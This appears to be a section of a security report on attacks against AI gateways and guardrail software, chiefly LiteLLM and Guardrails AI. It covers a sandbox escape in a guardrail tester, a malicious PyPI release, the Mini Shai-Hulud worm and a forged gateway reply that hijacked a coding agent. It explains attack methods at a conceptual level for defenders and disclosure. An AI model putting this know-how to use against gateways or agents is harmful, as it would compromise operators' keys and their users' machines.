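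In June the flaw became more dangerous for anyone who had not updated, because attackers no longer needed a key to exploit it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai had combined the flaw with CVE-2026-48710, a login bypass in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses to handle requests. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue on 8 June, more than six weeks after the advisory. NIST's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* lists a score of 8.7 and a deadline that gave agencies two weeks to respond this time.

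Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway. It believes with high confidence that the attack began through the gateway's exposed interface, and it found the evidence consistent with this combination of flaws. The attacker first collected passwords and keys from the running gateway, including the database login, and used that login to copy records of models and virtual keys. The attacker also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and left a way to get back in. Microsoft does not name the victim or say how many records the attacker took.

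Wiz ran decoy LiteLLM servers and saw attackers take the master key from the running program. It also cites outside researchers who have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws.

Some companies had LiteLLM inside another product. The database flaw did not affect Red Hat's products because they did not contain the vulnerable versions. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* lists two of them, Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI, as affected by the command flaw, which is also present in much older releases of LiteLLM. The Starlette flaw was more widespread. OSTIF, a non-profit that supports open-source security work, lists several other widely used AI projects affected by that flaw, including vLLM, a program for running language models.

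### Later flaws in LiteLLM

Companies that installed version 1.83.7 in April soon needed to update again. In June the security company Obsidian disclosed other LiteLLM flaws that an attacker with an ordinary developer's or contractor's account could combine. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* advised administrators to install version 1.83.14.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) covers the bypass of LiteLLM's management login that version 1.84.0 fixed, and GitLab links it to the advisory GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w. The bypass is LiteLLM's version of the Starlette problem, and the flaw in Starlette itself is CVE-2026-48710. GitLab gives the LiteLLM flaw the maximum score of 10 but says that most installations are not affected, because many common systems placed in front of a gateway block the attack.

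A second flaw in how LiteLLM checked keys, CVE-2026-59822, followed in July. Unlike the April flaw, it did not involve SQL. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), when a key failed the check on the gateway's connection to external tools, LiteLLM could treat the caller as logged in anyway. An outsider could then use the company's tools and the services behind them. Wiz discovered the flaw and later saw attackers exploit it on its decoys.

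CISA added more LiteLLM and Starlette flaws to its catalogue on 2 September (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

### Flaws in other gateways

Other gateways have had comparable problems, several involving server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Gateways are useful targets for this because they can often reach internal systems that outsiders cannot.

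Portkey has had two such flaws. It fixed the first in version 1.14.0. The second affects versions from 1.14.0 onwards and could expose the keys used to access model providers, according to *CVE-2026-82270* (2026) in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a fix exists. OSV lists version 1.15.2 as both affected and fixed. When the security vendor HOL checked on 13 October, it found no reported fix and no record that anyone had exploited the flaw.

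Bifrost, another open-source gateway, had a flaw that could let an outsider run code. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001684572* (2026) explains that the attack works when the login for management functions is off, which is the default before version 2.0.0. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-86242* notes that the flaw allows only request forgery on Bifrost's published Docker image. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-55245* records a separate request-forgery flaw in Bifrost, which version 1.5.17 fixed.

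The closest parallel to LiteLLM's April flaw is in New API, a gateway from QuantumNous. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9305* (2026) reports an SQL injection flaw in the gateway's search of users' payments, scored 2.1 under CVSS 4.0 and 6.3 under CVSS 3. A working exploit was already public, and according to the record, the supplier did not respond when the flaw's finder contacted it. GitLab, whose advisory database lists LiteLLM's flaws, patched a flaw in its own AI Gateway in February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026020918* (2026), that flaw let a user with limited privileges run code.

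LiteLLM has more entries in CISA's catalogue than any of these gateways, but that is weak evidence that its code is worse. It is one of the most widely used gateways, so it attracts attackers and the researchers who set up decoys to watch them, and its bug bounty encourages people to report flaws. Other gateways may have fewer published flaws because they have had less attention.

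## LiteLLM's guardrail tester and the code it ran

CVE-2026-40217 was in a feature meant to make the gateway safer, unlike the database flaw, which was in LiteLLM's login check. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python and test them on the gateway's server before using them on real traffic. The tester was supposed to confine the code it ran but didn't do so reliably, so someone with an administrator's credential could use it to run any command the gateway could run.

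### Why a gateway runs its administrators' code

Ready-made guardrails look for things most companies worry about, such as card numbers and insults. A company may also have its own rules, for example that an assistant must not quote prices to customers in a certain country. Cloudera, a data-software company whose product has a similar feature, suggests Python for tasks its built-in filters can't handle: business rules, checks that depend on earlier events, and calls to outside services.

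LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes a custom guardrail as a short function that receives the text of a request or an answer and allows it, blocks it, changes it or lets it through with a note in the log. The examples include a function that blocks US social security numbers and another that masks email addresses.

A small mistake in a function like this could block thousands of harmless messages or let through the data the function was meant to catch, so administrators need to test it first. LiteLLM's *Guardrail Testing Playground* lets them run several guardrails on the same sample text and compare the results. Running the test on the gateway is convenient because the finished guardrail will run there too, but the gateway then has to accept a program over the network and run it next to the company's provider keys.

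The flaw seems to be about as old as the feature. The earliest affected version is 1.81.8, and LiteLLM's notes for the next release, *v1.81.9*, list custom code guardrails among the updates.

### Sandboxes and lists of forbidden words

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do. Web browsers, for example, run websites' code in sandboxes to keep it from reading the user's files. The strongest sandboxes enforce their limits from outside the program, through the operating system or a separate virtual machine. LiteLLM's sandbox ran code inside the gateway's own process and relied largely on a filter that searched its text for forbidden terms.

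Such a filter can stop careless mistakes, but it can't reliably confine a general programming language. Python offers unlimited ways to write the same operation, and the list covers only those its author thought of. The filter also checks the program before it runs, but much of what a program does is determined only as it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and similar limits apply to other questions about what a program will do. A filter can be safe only if it also refuses harmless programs that it can't verify.

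Adding words to the list doesn't change this, because an attacker needs to find only one dangerous expression that the defender didn't anticipate. It is safer to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If that list omits something, a legitimate guardrail stops working and an administrator complains, which is much better than letting an attacker in.

LiteLLM fixed the flaw by replacing its sandbox with RestrictedPython, an open-source package that accepts only part of the Python language. Guardrail code can now use only the functions LiteLLM provides, and it can't open files or load other Python packages. According to the current documentation, LiteLLM also limits each run to 30 seconds and, to prevent server-side request forgery, blocks requests to internal network addresses that the operator has not approved.

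The new sandbox is stronger, but it still runs guardrails inside the gateway's process, so anyone who escaped it could reach the same keys as before. A separate container with no credentials would better limit the damage from an escape, but every message would have to travel to that container and back.

### Who could use the flaw

According to OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026), an attacker needed an administrator's credential to reach the tester in default configurations. That makes the flaw less urgent than the database flaw, which needed no credential, but an attacker had several ways to get an administrator's credential.

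The simplest way to get the master key was to guess it. LiteLLM's documentation contains an example key, so anyone can look up the key of an operator who copied the example unchanged. Some operators set no master key, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) warns that a gateway without one could treat any caller as an administrator.

Other flaws could also supply the credential. The database that attackers could read in April typically held the master key among the gateway's stored settings. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026) explains that in versions before 1.83.14, an ordinary user could create a key that reached administrator-only functions. The attack chain that Obsidian disclosed in June combined that flaw with the weak sandbox to gain control of the server from an ordinary account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian presented the chain as a demonstration, with no sign that attackers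 had used it.

OSV lists two severity scores based on different levels of attacker access. The score is 8.8 for an attacker with low privileges, under version 3.1 of the scoring system, and 7.5 for one with high privileges, under version 4.0. The high-privilege requirement fits OSV's description better, at least for a gateway with a strong master key and no other flaws.

### What the attacker gained

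The default Docker image ran LiteLLM as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. Root inside a container can change everything in the container and is a better starting point for attacking the host machine, though it does not automatically control the host. An ordinary account would have limited that damage but would not have protected the provider keys, which the gateway has to read under any account.

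An attacker who controls the gateway can also change the model's answers. Obsidian demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer typed a greeting, the hijacked gateway returned a forged reply that gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. A company that looks only for stolen keys after a break-in could miss this kind of attack.

CVE-2026-40217 arguably gave administrators little access they didn't already have. LiteLLM deliberately lets them connect the gateway to tools that run as programs on the same machine, and The Hacker News reports that Obsidian Security still took control of a server this way on version 1.88.0, well after the sandbox fix. Obsidian's *Breaking LiteLLM* therefore advises companies to treat a LiteLLM administrator as having access to the whole host.

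That advice is sound, but it doesn't make the flaw harmless. An administrator knows that connecting a new tool will run a program, but has good reason to think that code in a guardrail tester described as sandboxed can't reach the company's keys, and so may let a colleague use the tester.

### Which version fixed it

Version 1.83.10 fixed the flaw, although the advisory's text gives 1.83.11 as the version to install. The advisory's own list of affected versions stops at 1.83.9. LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* lists the new sandbox among its changes, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) also gives 1.83.10 as the fixed version. LiteLLM's list of changes for 1.83.11 doesn't mention the sandbox, so the advisory's reference to 1.83.11 appears to be a mistake.

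The change appeared in test build 1.83.9, and 1.83.10 was the first stable release to contain it. A company that upgraded only to 1.83.7, which fixed the database flaw, still had the weak sandbox. LiteLLM's notice about the database flaw recommended 1.83.10, so companies that followed it fixed both problems. Version 1.83.14 is a better minimum because it also closes the route from an ordinary account to the administrators' functions.

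### The live guardrails had less protection than the tests

CVE-2026-59821 affected the functions that create and update the guardrails used on real traffic. In versions before 1.82.0, these functions did not apply the tester's checks, so they could accept dangerous code that the tester refused.

An attack through a live guardrail could also do more lasting harm than one through a test, which runs once on sample text. A live guardrail can run on every request, so an attacker who installed one could keep reading customers' messages until somebody noticed. Obsidian advises companies to review every custom code guardrail on their gateways for this reason.

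Version 1.82.0 gave live guardrails the same checks as the tester. But those checks included the list of forbidden words, which researchers had already reported as inadequate, so live guardrails remained poorly protected until 1.83.10. The two CVEs overlap in some accounts, such as that of The Hacker News, which follows Obsidian in including the missing checks on live guardrails in CVE-2026-40217.

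LiteLLM's advisory scored CVE-2026-59821 at 2.1 ("low"). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 because the attacker could run any Python code in the gateway's process and read any secret there. The two organisations used different versions of the scoring system, but that explains only part of the gap. GitLab used the same version as Red Hat and reached 4.7, because it rated the harm to the gateway's data and operation as low. Red Hat's rating is more convincing because the gateway holds provider keys.

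INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) dates the record to 8 July, months after the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821* includes CISA's assessment from the next day, which recorded no exploitation.

### From the first report to the advisory

X41 D-Sec, a German security company, found the weak sandbox on 13 February 2026. According to the timeline in the company's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM acknowledged the report on 18 February and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week.

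Obsidian independently reported the same weakness on 19 February. Five days later LiteLLM merged a partial fix, which added checks on who could manage guardrails but left the list of forbidden words in place. Obsidian then opened a public GitHub issue to ask whether its email had arrived, and had received no answer by 1 April.

X41 asked again on 20 March and sent an urgent message on 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The message to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. The next day X41 brought in other contacts at the company and a private mailing list where Linux distributors share news of unpublished flaws. Flaws shared on that list may stay secret only for a limited time, which in this case ended on 8 April. Before then, LiteLLM acknowledged the report twice more and, on 6 April, asked X41 to resubmit it through GitHub.

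X41 published its notice on 8 April, with no patch available. The notice advised operators to block the tester, keep the management functions off untrusted networks and stop running LiteLLM as root. The copy that X41 sent to a public security mailing list left this advice out by mistake. Solar Designer (2026) replied on the list in *Re*, thanking X41 for publishing on time and supplying the missing steps.

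LiteLLM merged the new sandbox into its public code on 15 April, and Obsidian dates the stable release to 22 April. Until then, operators had spent two weeks with a public flaw and no stable release that fixed it. GitHub had listed the flaw on 10 April. The description preserved in GCVE's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) gave the affected software as LiteLLM "through 2026-04-08", a date instead of a version number, and did not mention that an attacker needed an administrator's credential. A reviewed advisory with both missing details replaced it on 11 May.

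### Whether X41 should have waited

X41 had good reasons to publish. LiteLLM had known about the flaw for seven weeks and had missed its own estimate by more than a month. Two research teams had found the weakness within days of each other, so attackers could well have found it too. Operators could protect themselves without a patch by blocking the test function, with little disruption, but only if they knew about the problem. LiteLLM replaced the sandbox within a week of publication, although the earlier work may have been nearly finished by then.

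The argument for waiting to publish is that X41's notice also informed attackers and included a working demonstration. Many operators don't read security mailing lists and would have acted only on an update or a warning from their scanner. LiteLLM was recovering from the March attack, which may explain some of the delay, but the fix was already late when the attack began.

After the October compromise, LiteLLM announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. The company's reason is that AI agents can use a public patch as "an immediate blueprint" for an attack. The registry could help organisations that get the early fixes, but everyone else would wait longer, without knowing that they had anything to block in the meantime.

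On balance, X41 was right to warn operators on 8 April, but it could have withheld the demonstration until a stable release was out, since operators didn't need the demonstration to apply the workarounds. Skilled attackers might have rebuilt the attack from LiteLLM's public code anyway, though less skilled ones would probably have needed longer.

### What the decoy gateways recorded

Attackers began looking for the tester a week after X41's notice. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the tester on its decoy servers, or honeypots, between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Of these, 520 were identical probes on the first day, and the other 49 came over the following weeks.

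Zenity gives 15 April as the day of the fix, but LiteLLM only merged the new code that day. A company that used only stable releases could not have installed it for another week. The timing is consistent with LiteLLM's worry about public patches, but X41's demonstration had also been public for a week by then, so the data can't show which of the two prompted the probes.

The senders guessed 47 different keys and sent 64 requests with no key. This suggests they were looking for gateways whose operators had kept an example key or set none. A long random master key would have blocked those guesses, even on a gateway with the old sandbox.

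None of these figures measures how many companies attackers broke into. A decoy has no customers and no real provider keys, and its owner wants attackers to find it. One automated program can send hundreds of requests in a day, so 520 identical probes may come from one or two people. On real gateways, many of these requests would have failed because the operator had set a strong key, blocked the tester or kept the gateway off the internet.

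The decoys could also miss serious attacks, because someone who had stolen a company's master key would go straight to that company's gateway. Zenity's data is good evidence that people were trying to exploit the flaw before the stable fix came out, but it can't show how often they succeeded.

It is also unclear how many gateways still have the old sandbox. In November 2026 the most downloaded versions of LiteLLM on pepy.tech, a site that tracks downloads from PyPI, were all newer than the fix. The top version, 1.97.0, had 4.1% of the quarter's downloads, so downloads were spread across many versions. A gateway that someone installed in March and never updated would not appear in those figures.

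## Guardrails AI: file parsing, plug-in installation and a malicious release

Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library from a company of the same name, offers developers a large collection of prewritten checks. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers published three flaws in the library's code, each of which let an outsider's file or package do more than a developer would expect. In May 2026, an attacker also published a malicious version of the library.

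### How the library checks an answer

Suppose a developer wants a language model to invent pets for a game, each with a name and a species. According to Guardrails AI's *Introduction*, the developer describes this structure in Python with Pydantic, a package for defining data structures. If the model supports function calling, which returns data in a set format, the Guardrails library uses it to get an answer with the right structure. Otherwise, the library adds the description to the prompt.

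An answer can have the right structure and still be unsuitable, for instance if a pet has an obscene name. The developer therefore attaches validators, small programs that each check one property of the text. According to Guardrails AI's *Validators*, a validator either passes a value, usually without changing it, or fails it. The developer decides in advance what the library does after a failure, such as raising an error or asking the model to try again.

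The company's page on PyPI lists 76 projects, most of them validators. One accepts only text of exactly two words. Others check for toxic language, competitors' names or API keys. Some depend on outside software. The validator for postal addresses uses Google Maps, and one of those for personal data uses Presidio. Several send the text to a second language model, so adding a validator can mean sending customers' messages to another company.

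In February 2024 Guardrails AI opened the Guardrails Hub, a public store for validators, and invited developers everywhere to contribute (Guardrails AI, 2024). Outsiders can submit a validator with a command-line tool or register one through a web form. A small team can, for instance, use a toxicity classifier from the Hub instead of building its own. But a validator is a program that usually runs inside the application, so a harmful one could read whatever the application can read.

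### Specification files that could read other files

Developers can also describe the structure of an answer in RAIL, a file format the company invented. RAIL is based on XML, a common text format for structured data. Both flaws that researchers published in 2024 were in the code that reads RAIL files.

XML lets a document refer to another file, and a program that reads the document may insert that file's contents. This is useful for splitting a long document into parts, but a document from a stranger can refer to a private file on the machine that reads it. Security researchers call this an XML external entity flaw, and the usual remedy is to switch the feature off.

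This flaw, CVE-2024-6961, affected all versions of Guardrails AI before 0.5.0. Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog found it. JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001035519* (2024) includes a demonstration in which the model's answer contained the contents of a system file from the machine running the library. The contents had to pass through the prompt to reach the answer, so the model provider would have received them too.

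An attacker had to get a victim to load a RAIL file and then see the result. If a developer copied a bad example from a forum, the attacker usually wouldn't have seen the answer, because it would have appeared on the developer's own screen. The flaw was a more realistic danger for a service that let customers upload their own specifications and showed them the answers. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) gives the flaw a score of 5.9 ("medium"), which seems fair. The score assumes a difficult attack that can reveal data but can't change it.

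### Specification files that could run code

RAIL files were still unsafe in version 0.5.0. A RAIL file can include settings for its validators, such as a maximum length. The library ran some of these settings as Python expressions, so a file could contain a program in place of a number. A safer parser would accept only plain values, such as numbers, text and lists.

This flaw, CVE-2024-45858, was more serious than the file-reading one because the attacker's code could send data out from the victim's machine, so the attacker did not need to see the model's answer. The victim still had to load a malicious file. *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, suggests that the file might come from a forum or a GitHub repository. That is plausible because developers often copy configuration files and may inspect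 them less carefully than programs. But an attacker would have had to deceive developers one at a time, whereas anyone who could reach a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway could attack it directly. Neither HiddenLayer nor GitLab reports an attack that used the flaw.

HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as vulnerable, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) lists every version from 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10. GitLab's range is safer to follow, because HiddenLayer's own timeline also gives 0.5.10 as the version with the fix.

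That timeline also shows how slow it was to report the flaw to a small company. Leo Ring, an intern at HiddenLayer, found the flaw, and HiddenLayer first contacted the project's administrators on 8 July 2024. Eight days later the company replied with an email address for the report. The next entry is 6 September, when HiddenLayer made a last attempt at contact before publishing. The company answered that day and released the fix 11 days later, on 17 September. HiddenLayer published its advisory on 18 September. It is unclear whether anyone sent the report to the email address in July, so the company may not be to blame for the gap.

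The company's introduction now uses Pydantic instead of RAIL, so fewer new users probably load RAIL files. But its page on validators still has an example that loads one. Even with an up-to-date library, developers who use the format should be as careful with a RAIL file from a stranger as with a program from a stranger.

### Install scripts from the Hub

The third flaw, CVE-2026-31233, was in the command that installs validators from the Hub. Each Hub package came with a manifest, a short file describing it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), the manifest could name a script, which the library ran after installation without checking it properly. There are ordinary reasons to run such a script. For example, some validators need a machine-learning model, which the install command can download.

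To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to publish a package on the Hub, and a victim had to install it. The company's documentation describes how to submit a validator but not how staff review submissions, so it is hard to judge how difficult publishing a malicious package would be. An attacker could also steal the credentials of someone already allowed to publish.

GitLab's entry scores the flaw 9.8 ("critical"), on the assumption that the attacker needs no privileges and the victim does nothing. Neither assumption fits the entry's description. If the attacker needs an ordinary publisher's access and the victim has to install the package, the same formula gives 8.0 ("high").

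It is also debatable how much the flaw added to the risk of installing a validator. An attacker who can publish a validator can put harmful code in the validator itself, and it will run as soon as an application uses it. The install script added risk mainly because it ran earlier. It would run even if a developer installed a validator and then decided not to use it, or if a build machine held valuable credentials but only prepared the software for use elsewhere.

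No public source confirms whether the company fixed this. GitLab's entry lists no solution and links to no patch or statement from the maintainers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* gives 0.6.7 as the last affected version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-40120* (2026) lists versions before 0.6.8 as affected, which would make 0.6.8 the fix, but the database could have simply taken the next release after the last one listed as affected. Depscope lists 0.6.8 and many later versions, up to 0.10.0. The finder may have tested only 0.6.7, so later versions could have the same behaviour.

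A change in how the company distributes validators may matter more than a patch. In its introduction, the company now tells developers to get validators from PyPI with pip, Python's standard installer, which does not use the Hub's manifest. PyPI's system for reporting and quarantining malware also covers these validators, and developers can use lock files to get the same file each time. But the company's page on validators still describes the Hub's install command, so some developers will keep using it.

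### The malicious release of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI, numbered 0.10.1 to follow the genuine 0.10.0. According to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), researchers identified the malware within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), from the security company SafeDep, supports this timing because its update from about 03:05 UTC already mentions the quarantine.

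| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, about 01:00 | The attacker publishes version 0.10.1 |
| 12 May, by about 03:05 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| 12 May, 05:49 | OSV publishes a malware entry |
| 13 May, 21:00 | The company's deadline for cancelling its users' API keys |
| 19 May, 15:40 | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database |
| 5 June | The CVE record appears |

The advisory warns anyone who installed the version "on May 11, 2026". That date is correct in California, but in UTC the whole attack took place on 12 May. Many servers use UTC for their logs, so a company that searched those logs for 11 May would have found no trace of the attack.

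The malware ran when a program loaded the library, and only on Linux, the system that most servers and build machines use. It downloaded a second program from a server the attackers controlled. SafeDep could not recover that program. Google's open-source security team reported in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) that the malware steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages.

Far fewer people were at risk than in the March attack on LiteLLM. According to depscope, Guardrails AI is downloaded about 54,000 times a week, or roughly five times a minute, compared with about 1,700 times a minute for LiteLLM. At the usual rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded Guardrails AI about 650 times in two hours, and some of those downloads would have been of an older version.

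The company found no sign that anyone had taken user data through its own systems, and it saw no requests to those systems from version 0.10.1. This is some evidence that the attackers did not use the malware against the company's services. But it is little evidence of what happened to users, because the malware contacted the attackers' server and did not need to contact the company's.

The company also announced that it would cancel every API key for the Hub and for Snowglobe, another of its products, at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 13 May, 44 hours after the upload. Cancelling the keys protected users who didn't read the warning, but it also inconvenienced those who had never installed the malicious version. It didn't cover the cloud and model-provider keys on affected machines, which users had to replace themselves.

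As in March, the quarantine blocked the safe versions too. The advisory's interim instruction was to get 0.10.0 from GitHub by its version label. Users therefore had to trust that label soon after an attacker had access to the company's GitHub projects. An exact commit would have been a safer reference. The company later released 0.10.2. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-45758*, lists both 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as safe.

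### How the attacker was able to publish

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* describes the attack as a supply chain compromise in one entry and attributes it to a "pypi account takeover" in the title of another. The text under that second title instead describes an attack on 19 May through an account on npm, the JavaScript registry, and appears to be a standard notice about another group of packages.

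The company's security advisory supports the description of a pipeline attack. As Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises it, someone stole an employee's personal access token for GitHub and used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's projects. The workflows exposed the secrets that the company used to release software, so the attacker could publish 0.10.1 without taking over anyone's PyPI account.

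Before this explanation was available, SafeDep found that the attacker had not used the library's normal release workflow. The two accounts can both be true if the attacker collected the publishing secret through other workflows and then uploaded the package directly.

How the attacker got the employee's token is unknown. Malicious npm packages were collecting GitHub tokens on the same day, so the employee may have installed one, but no published account confirms this.

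PyPI (2025) had warned about this weakness eight months earlier, in September 2025, when it described a campaign in which attackers changed GitHub workflows to send out any PyPI publishing tokens stored there. The attackers obtained some tokens, and PyPI cancelled the ones it knew about. Those attackers apparently did not use the tokens on PyPI, whereas the attacker in the Guardrails AI case did use the stolen secret.

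If Guardrails AI had used the short-lived credentials that LiteLLM adopted after March, there would have been no permanent PyPI token to steal. But an attacker who could start workflows might have tried to start the release workflow. As in LiteLLM's October compromise, an approval rule would have helped only if the attacker couldn't use the stolen token to remove it.

After the attack, elfrost's *guardrails-ai/guardrails* (2026), a developer's security scan from 19 May, found that a workflow for publishing validators still wrote a publishing token to a file on the build machine, where other code running in the same build could have read it. The scan did not find that anyone had done so.

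### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

The malicious release was a small part of a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. The two PyPI packages were Guardrails AI and Mistral AI's official package for using its models. The npm packages included 65 from the automation company UiPath and an OpenSearch client with 1.3 million weekly downloads. The attackers published the npm versions over a span of about five hours.

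The campaign used a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It searched each infected machine for credentials, including those for publishing packages, and used them to infect more software. It also added settings to victims' code repositories that could make the coding tools Claude Code and VS Code run the worm when another developer opened the project. The attackers made hasty mistakes. For example, SafeDep found that the malware in one Mistral package could not start because it looked for a file under the wrong name.

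There is good evidence that the people behind the npm malware also attacked Guardrails AI, because the malicious version downloaded its second program from a server that also appeared in that malware. Their identity is less certain. The server displayed a message signed by TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack in March, but anyone could have written the signature. Google's team also named TeamPCP, as did The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026).

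LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models but reported that the campaign did not affect it. It contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using Mistral's package, so it never included the malicious code. This is a practical argument for having fewer dependencies, although LiteLLM's staff have to write and maintain the connection themselves.

### Why some malicious packages had valid provenance attestations

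A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. It lists the source repository, the build workflow and the service that ran it. Anyone can check the signature and compare these details with what they expect. An attacker who publishes a package with a name very close to that of a popular one can copy the code and description, but can't produce a valid attestation from the original project's repository.

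Some malicious packages in the May campaign nevertheless had valid attestations. They came from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes.

According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for how organisations build software, the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's genuine release workflow. The code obtained the short-lived credential that proves the workflow's identity and used it to publish and sign the packages. The attestations therefore correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, even though the attackers had infiltrated the build.

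SLSA's Build Level 2, which npm's attestations reach, requires a hosted service to build the package and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't affect another and no build can reach the signing credentials. Several reports said the malicious packages had Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, because the build service did not meet the isolation requirements, and argues that a service that met them would have blocked the attack.

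SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the argument is sound for this attack, which depended on one build affecting another. Level 3 would not stop every attack on a release workflow. If an attacker gets malicious code accepted into the source repository, even a perfectly isolated build will produce a malicious package with an accurate attestation. On GitHub, projects reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow in place of their own, so they also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

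Simpler checks could have helped. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malware failed because a test had detected a problem, but by then the packages were already public. An alert for any package from a failed run would have drawn attention to the attack within minutes. An independent organisation could also build the same source code on its own machines and compare the results. A difference may reveal tampering with the original build, provided that the project normally produces identical files each time.

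Attestations would probably have been more useful against the malicious version of Guardrails AI. An attacker who uploads a package directly with a stolen token normally can't attach an attestation from the project's release workflow. If earlier versions had attestations and users' installers required them, the installers would have rejected 0.10.1. The same check could have caught LiteLLM's malicious releases in March, which also seem to have been direct uploads. It would not have caught the October release, which LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed.

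In November 2026, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key, so an attacker can no longer steal one. But the TanStack attackers didn't need a stored key, because they used the identity of the workflow they had entered.

### What the library inherits from LiteLLM

Guardrails AI depends on LiteLLM, so LiteLLM's flaws can affect people who chose only Guardrails AI. On 19 May 2026, elfrost's scan found that Guardrails AI's source code accepted LiteLLM versions from 1.37.14 to just below 1.82.6. The scan matched seven published advisories to versions in that range, including those for the database flaw, the command flaw and the weak guardrail sandbox, which LiteLLM fixed only in versions 1.83.7 and 1.83.10. Anyone who installed Guardrails AI with those limits could not get the fixes.

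Depscope's copy of the published package's metadata lists LiteLLM but not the versions allowed. The scan took the version limits from pyproject.toml, which build tools normally use to generate a package's metadata, so the limits probably apply to versions built from that code. The scan did not examine a published package to confirm this.

The known LiteLLM flaws are also less dangerous here than their scores suggest. The database flaw, the command flaw and the weak sandbox are all in LiteLLM's gateway. Guardrails AI uses LiteLLM as a library to call models, so in most installations the gateway isn't running and attackers can't connect to it. Elfrost wrote that all seven advisories would be "applicable" to anyone installing Guardrails AI at the time. All seven did cover the LiteLLM version being installed, but an attacker couldn't necessarily exploit every flaw.

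The limits could cause harm if a company ran the LiteLLM gateway and Guardrails AI in the same Python environment, which can normally hold only one version of each package. Guardrails AI would then require the gateway to stay at version 1.82.5 or older, leaving the database flaw open to attack. The company could avoid the conflict by running Guardrails AI on a separate server, as LiteLLM's example does.

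The same limits also excluded 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, the malicious LiteLLM releases of March, and would have excluded the malicious 1.107.0 in October if they were still in place. Elfrost could not tell whether the developers had set the upper limit for a reason or had just not revisited it. They may have added it in response to the March attack, when several other projects changed their limits. If so, a sensible emergency measure later prevented security updates because nobody removed it.

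A company could easily miss these problems. depscope rated version 0.10.0 "safe to use" and listed no known vulnerabilities, because it counted only flaws in Guardrails AI itself. Elfrost's scan of the library's source code also missed the LiteLLM problem, which appeared only when a separate tool, pip-audit, compared the dependencies with published advisories. Elfrost reported the findings publicly to the project on the day of the scan.

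Other guardrail products also expose their users to this risk by integrating Guardrails AI. NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* describes how to add validators from the Hub to NeMo Guardrails, which requires installing Guardrails AI. Users who choose the validator that finds personal data with Presidio need NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, LiteLLM and Presidio for a single check. Each has its own maintainers and security updates, and a version limit in one can prevent users from installing a fix for another.

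## Prompt-injection classifiers and what they miss

A prompt-injection classifier estimates whether a text is an attack, so it can miss one even if its code has no flaw. Its miss rate depends on the text, so a classifier that does well on its developer's test can do badly on a customer's data.

### From text to a score

Most of these classifiers are small language models. Developers collect thousands of texts, label each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjust the model until it scores the attacks close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The finished model then scores new texts. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's guide to its current classifier, a greeting scores 0.001 and an obvious attack scores 1.000.

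The application flags or blocks any text whose score reaches its threshold. A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. Prompt Guard 2's limit is 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and check each part. A long document therefore gets many checks, each of which can produce a false alarm.

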